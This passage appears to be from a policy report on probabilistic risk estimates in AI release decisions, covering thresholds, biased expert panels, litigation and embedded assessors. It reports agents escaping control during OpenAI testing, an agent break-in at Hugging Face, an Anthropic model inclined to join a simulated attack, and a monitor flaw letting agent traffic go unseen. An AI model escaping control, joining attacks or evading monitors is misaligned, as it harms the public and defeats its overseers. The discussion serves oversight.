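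Jackson and colleagues describe proposals for "red lines" in AI, modelled on the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Under a red line, some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, so in a decision tree it removes an option before anyone calculates its value. But almost any release adds some tiny chance of disaster, so a red line still needs to specify a maximum probability or a measurable ability of the model. Jackson and colleagues criticise phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too vague to enforce.

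### Expected value or a fixed limit

A risk threshold limits how much estimated risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator forbids any release with more than a 0.1% chance of causing the $50bn disaster. The developer could then release an untested model only if q was 1% or less, and a model that had passed the test only if q had been about 4% or less before the test. If the developer decided by expected value instead, it could test the model and release it after a pass for any q up to 29%.

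A single limit does not adjust for how useful the model is. For a release that earns $500m, this limit has the same effect as pricing the disaster at $500bn. For a model that would earn only $20m, it is too loose, because it allows a 0.08% chance of the disaster, which costs $40m on average, twice what the release would earn.

Many industries therefore use two limits. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If q were 0.9%, the AI developer could release untested under the 0.1% limit. Testing would cost the developer about $113m in delay and lost sales and prevent $36m of expected harm. With two limits,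 someone would have to judge whether a cost three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

Regulators have rarely derived their risk limits from costs and benefits. Most seem to have copied them from other industries, according to Koessler and colleagues. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, limits on the yearly probability range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some limits deliberately depart from expected value. Dutch nuclear rules require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely, although ten times less likely would be enough to keep expected deaths the same.

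Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should inform release decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They would prefer regulators to set the limits, since the harm falls largely on outsiders. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to find a lower risk. In the example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would earn about $475m by reporting a q of 0.9% when its experts had said 5%.

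The case for a fixed limit is strongest when the developer's interests differ from everyone else's. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned about its technology or how much of the harm it would bear. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. A company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits either way.

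A cap on risk doesn't determine how long a company will have to wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines a ceiling of about 1% a month on the risk of catastrophe with a promise that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months. Without more safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, the halvings take about three months each, or 17 months in total.

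On those figures, the company can keep both promises. If safety research is only somewhat less productive than assumed, the company could do the safety work first and then develop the model at its original pace. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert the risk and the lost services into a common unit. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is only half as productive as the example assumes, no schedule can satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline, and the regulator will have to decide which promise to break.

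## Which organisational failures would follow, and can they be prevented?

An AI developer that used probabilities in its release decisions would probably repeat the mistakes of earlier organisations that tried this. Nine failures seem likely. The table gives an earlier case of each and the countermeasure that looks most useful.

| Failure | Earlier case | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates drift towards the answer the company wants | Production fell short of the central forecast at 27 of 32 Norwegian oil fields | Outside interviewers, and correction by past results |
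| Staff analyse a choice after making it, to justify it | Oil project teams picked an option, then promoted it | A decision rule written before the results |
| The launch date arrives before the estimates | Almost all oil and gas staff said that schedules often drive projects | A standing panel of experts |
| Colleagues count as independent experts | One group of cybersecurity specialists settled near 33%, another near 58% | Outsiders, and answers recorded before discussion |
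| Leaders ignore small probabilities of large harms | An Israeli official shrugged off a 10-point rise in the risk of war | A limit agreed before anyone sees the estimate |
| No outcome ever scores the forecasters | Meltdowns are too rare to test an estimate of their probability | Scored forecasts of nearer events |
| The threshold moves when a number crosses it | NASA officials treated unexpected damage to seals as a safety margin | Judging the model by both the old rule and the new one |
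| Staff avoid writing estimates that a court could see | The US Atomic Energy Commission withheld an accident estimate for eight years | A legal duty to keep the record, with some protection |
| The practice ends when its sponsor leaves | Google's first prediction market lapsed after its founder left | Permanent staff, or a law |

### Estimates that follow the launch

A risk estimate can become biased without anyone lying. Suppose a model multiplies four quantities, and staff set each one a fifth below their best guess. The estimated harm falls by 59%, although no single choice looks dishonest. Staff have a reason to do this, because a developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm can gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a lower estimate.

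An interviewer from outside the company can ask each expert who gains from a low answer, and can press for reasons that others can check. The evidence for this remedy is mostly that managers trust the results more, as they did at SmithKline Beecham. Correcting forecasts using past results has a better record. It removed nearly all of the optimism from Norway's oil forecasts, though the correction was too small for the newest fields.

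An AI developer could begin with the record of its own test environments. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November 2026. Staff who expect an environment to hold the next model should start from that figure and divide it by the number of tests, since 80 losses of control in 1,000 tests is 8% and 80 in a million is 1 in 12,500.

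Analysis done after the choice is harder to spot because it may be competent. A board can check for it by asking, before the tests begin, which result would make it hold the model back. If nobody can name one, the tests have no value of information. Safety cases are especially open to this failure because they are written to show that a system is acceptably safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for outsiders to try to prove a developer's safety claims false as well as true. The best-tested remedy comes from drug trials, where companies name the measure of success in advance and regulators hold them to it. OpenAI does something similar with its test scores, but it already had a model that needed Critical safeguards while it was still writing its standard for them.

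Time is a constraint for AI developers. A three-round expert survey takes three or four months, and OpenAI rated two models as Critical for cybersecurity within eleven weeks. But most of the survey time is spent waiting for busy experts to reply. The Israeli team of 1975 interviewed its experts in two days, and GSK's panels take half a day. A developer could train a standing panel and ask it only about what a new model changes.

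Convening a panel faster doesn't make evidence available sooner, though. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had six days inside OpenAI to investigate the July break-in. The GovAI researchers recount that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Experts asked that week to estimate the probability of a repeat would have had little evidence.

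### Experts who agree for the same reason

Agreement among twenty employees is weaker evidence than it looks. They have read the same test results, they work for the same managers, and their pay and shares depend on the same launch, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between the experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of experts has a correlation of r, a panel of n equally good experts gives as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

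| Size of panel | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If the errors in colleagues' judgements have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred colleagues provide no more information than two independent experts. Anthropic has polled its employees on whether its models can do a junior researcher's job. Nobody has measured how correlated the employees' errors are, but 0.5 is a plausible guess. Two or three outsiders with different training would add more information than another 50 employees.

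Recording each answer before the discussion, as GSK does, preserves the initial disagreement that discussion tends to remove, though it can't make colleagues independent. SaferAI's pilot showed how misleading agreement reached through discussion can be. Publishing the range of answers takes almost no effort and shows the board whether the panel agreed, which a median alone can't do.

Replacing colleagues with AI models could make matters worse. Developers already use their own models to grade other models during training. The GovAI researchers describe an Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

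### Small risks and unscored forecasts

A board that decides on one release at a time may reasonably consider a 1% chance of disaster small. But if the company releases ten models a year at 1% each, and the risks are independent, its chance of at least one disaster within five years is about 39%. At 0.1% each, it is about 5%. Analysts could show a board both figures. The evidence on whether this sort of thing works is mixed. National security professionals who saw probabilities as numbers were less willing to take risks than those who saw them in words, but the Israeli evidence suggests that it doesn't work.

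If a company agrees on a limit in advance, its decisions depend less on how leaders react to a number. Aircraft designers don't have to feel the difference between one failure in a billion flight hours and one in a hundred million, because they can apply the rule. But a limit also gives staff a number to aim for, so a company that adopts one has even more need of outside interviewers.

Feedback is the only proven way to find out whether the people giving the estimates are any good, and some chances to get it are being missed. The GovAI researchers suggest that outside assessors ask technical staff whether the current methods for aligning models will stay reliable over the next three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. The assessors could then check the answers on each date. The question would first have to be reworded, because "reliable" is too vague to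 pass the clairvoyance test.

Twenty such questions would be enough to catch gross overconfidence. If an engineer gives 90% forecasts and is well calibrated, they would average 18 right out of 20. An engineer who says 90% each time but is right only 70% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting 18 or more right, if the questions are independent. Detecting smaller errors, such as 90% forecasts that come true 85% of the time, would take hundreds of questions.

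### Moving the threshold

A company can have honest reasons to change a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical was vague, and staff who had worked with Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach that level, knew much more about what it required. But a company that wants to weaken a rule will give the same reason. Novartis's asthma drug shows how much a looser definition can be worth to someone who needs approval.

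The simplest safeguard is to judge the model that prompted a rule change by both the old rule and the new one, and to publish both results. If the model fails the old rule and passes the new one, outsiders can ask why. Laws help a little, because OpenAI has to give reasons for material changes to its legal framework, and outsiders can complain when they think a developer has broken its published rules. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) covers one such complaint, that OpenAI violated California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex. Such disputes are easier to settle when the rule contains a number that testers can measure.

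### Estimates that could end up in court

California is suing OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state's Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is relying on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants a court order, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

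The word "foreseeable" matters more than the penalty. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant only $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. But if an engineer had written in June that there was a 20% chance of agents escaping, the state's lawyers would have put that sentence on the first page of their filing. Employees who expect this will raise such risks by phone or not at all.

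The fear is reasonable, but avoiding numbers gives less protection than it seems to, because warnings in words can also be used against a company. California needed no internal probability to make its allegation. Its lawyers used OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and a statement by current and former employees that there is "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. When Florida sued in June, its Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Having few records to produce can look bad too, and California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

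A written number can also help the defence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of negligence under which a party is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, meaning the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose the developer in the decision tree, whose model might be dangerous, had released it untested. If its experts had put the danger at 5%, testing would have cost about $128m in delay and lost sales and prevented $200m of expected harm, so the file would show that the company should have tested. If their honest estimate had been 1%, testing would have cost about $114m and prevented $40m, and the file would support the decision.

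Howard thought there was no rational alternative to pricing life, but juries may disagree. In 1973 Ford's staff wrote a memo for regulators that compared the $137m cost of preventing fuel leaks in rollover crashes with $49.5m of deaths, injuries and burned vehicles, valuing each life at $200,000. After a magazine published it in 1977, many people took it as proof that Ford had put profit ahead of its customers' lives. The economist Kip Viscusi later found in experiments that mock jurors tended to punish companies more if they had weighed costs against lives.

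Companies can't solve this by giving the work to a consultant. The GovAI researchers cite the case of Capital One, where a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. Companies also can't destroy the records afterwards. In August 2026 a group of Republican state attorneys general led by Iowa's demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence about the break-in, Park reported for the news site Forkast. A company in that position has to keep what it has already written, which gives its staff another reason to write less.

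### Could the law protect or require such records?

Other industries have protected honest records by law. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them. Federal law also bars the national accident investigators' reports as evidence in suits for damages. Since 2005 hospitals have had a similar privilege for the safety analyses they send to approved outside organisations. In all three cases, courts can still obtain the underlying facts, such as a patient's chart.

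An AI law could treat elicited probabilities in the same way, protecting the experts' estimates and reasons while leaving agent logs, test results and management's messages unprotected. But victims would lose some of the best evidence of what a company knew. Companies would also be tempted to file embarrassing documents as safety analyses, and hospitals and patients have already fought in court over which documents qualify.

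A legal duty to write the estimate down would probably do more good than a privilege, because it would make not recording the estimate the riskier choice. Existing laws impose part of such a duty. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Without a duty, the GovAI researchers point out, developers that volunteer for scrutiny face exposure that others avoid by refusing. Lawmakers could combine this duty with a privilege by requiring every large developer to record its estimates and protecting those recorded on time.

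### Assessors inside the company

A duty would also keep the practice going after its sponsor has left. Companies can quickly scale back voluntary promises even while the sponsor is still there. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Nine weeks later the company signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise.

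| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
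| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Assessors like these are routine in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In AI, the best evidence for them is a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The employee found several flaws that Anthropic hadn't known about. For example, changing one setting made an agent's traffic look like something else, so the monitors skipped it. METR thought this would have been hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

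OpenAI's terms are tighter than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can ask it to redact non-public information. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

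One of the rules would make probability elicitation harder. As Mowshowitz quotes its terms, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can check a claim about software, but it has no independent way to establish an employee's belief that there is a 10% chance of a disaster, so OpenAI could keep that belief out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could still announce that OpenAI had declined, which would be awkward for the company.

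Independence has to cover money and careers as well as access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised, and the GovAI researchers recommend something similar for AI.

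Developers also influence what assessors publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but much less so for an unwelcome estimate. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR followed the good practice of stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Companies' own risk reports rarely give readers that assurance.

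Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo warned before the pilot that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if they have little influence on actual decisions. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to delay a release because of an assessor's findings.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make much of this compulsory (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in each company. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Policy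 on the AI Exponential* argued that developers should publish regular reports on their overall risk and have at least one qualified outsider publish a review of them.

Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. Decision analysts would agree. A decision tree uses a separate probability of disaster for each option, and the choice depends on the differences between those probabilities. Amodei's point is therefore a reason for developers to make more estimates.

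The proposal would help most with tight schedules and the loss of executive sponsors. Even a slow survey could nearly finish in 90 days, and the law would still apply after an executive resigned. The proposal would also put every developer under the same legal exposure. It would do much less about biased estimates. Unless the law requires a number or lets someone outside the company ask for one, a company can satisfy a duty to assess risk by describing it as "very low", as signatories of Europe's code can.

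Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One obvious worry is that an established company can afford to comply with rules that its smaller rivals can't. Anthropic would gain if the law kept rivals out, although a rule that delays each new generation of models would hurt the leading developers most.

Dave Karpf criticised an earlier version of Amodei's proposal, which asked for evaluators and cooperation on pacing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially if the company winning the race leads the effort. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that bank examiners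 are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The history of nuclear power supports him on penalties, since American plants kept doing risk assessments because the regulator could demand them. Amodei's November version, which includes a power to block training, would partly meet the objection, but only if Congress passes it.

### Is judgement without numbers any better?

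Most of the nine failures can happen without anyone using a probability. Colleagues on a panel can persuade one another that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, can reach that view after the launch date is fixed, and can reinterpret "sufficiently" when a model turns out to be worse than expected. Leaders can ignore a worrying paragraph as easily as a worrying number. An executive who never states a probability will never get a bad forecasting score. A company can also drop a habit of careful discussion without anyone noticing.

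Numbers make these failures easier to see. Feynman could ridicule NASA's managers because they had put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000. If they had written that the Shuttle was "very safe", he could only have offered a different opinion. Norway knows that its oil companies are overconfident because it made them file their estimates as ranges. Kent learned that his colleagues disagreed about Yugoslavia only when he asked them for odds. So the list of known failures is longer for numerical estimates than for unquantified judgement, partly because people can check numbers.

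However, people may accept a number when they would have questioned a paragraph, which is why the Reactor Safety Study's summary was so misleading. Asking national security professionals for their own numerical estimates made them more overconfident. Eliciting estimates also takes time from people who might otherwise be fixing something. The METR employee at Anthropic found the flaw in the monitors by attacking them, not by estimating how likely a flaw was.

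Those objections apply most strongly to using a number to decide whether a model is released. They are much weaker against having each member of a safety panel record a probability and a reason before the panel meets. The panel can still decide however it likes, and a year later someone can compare these records with what outside testers found.
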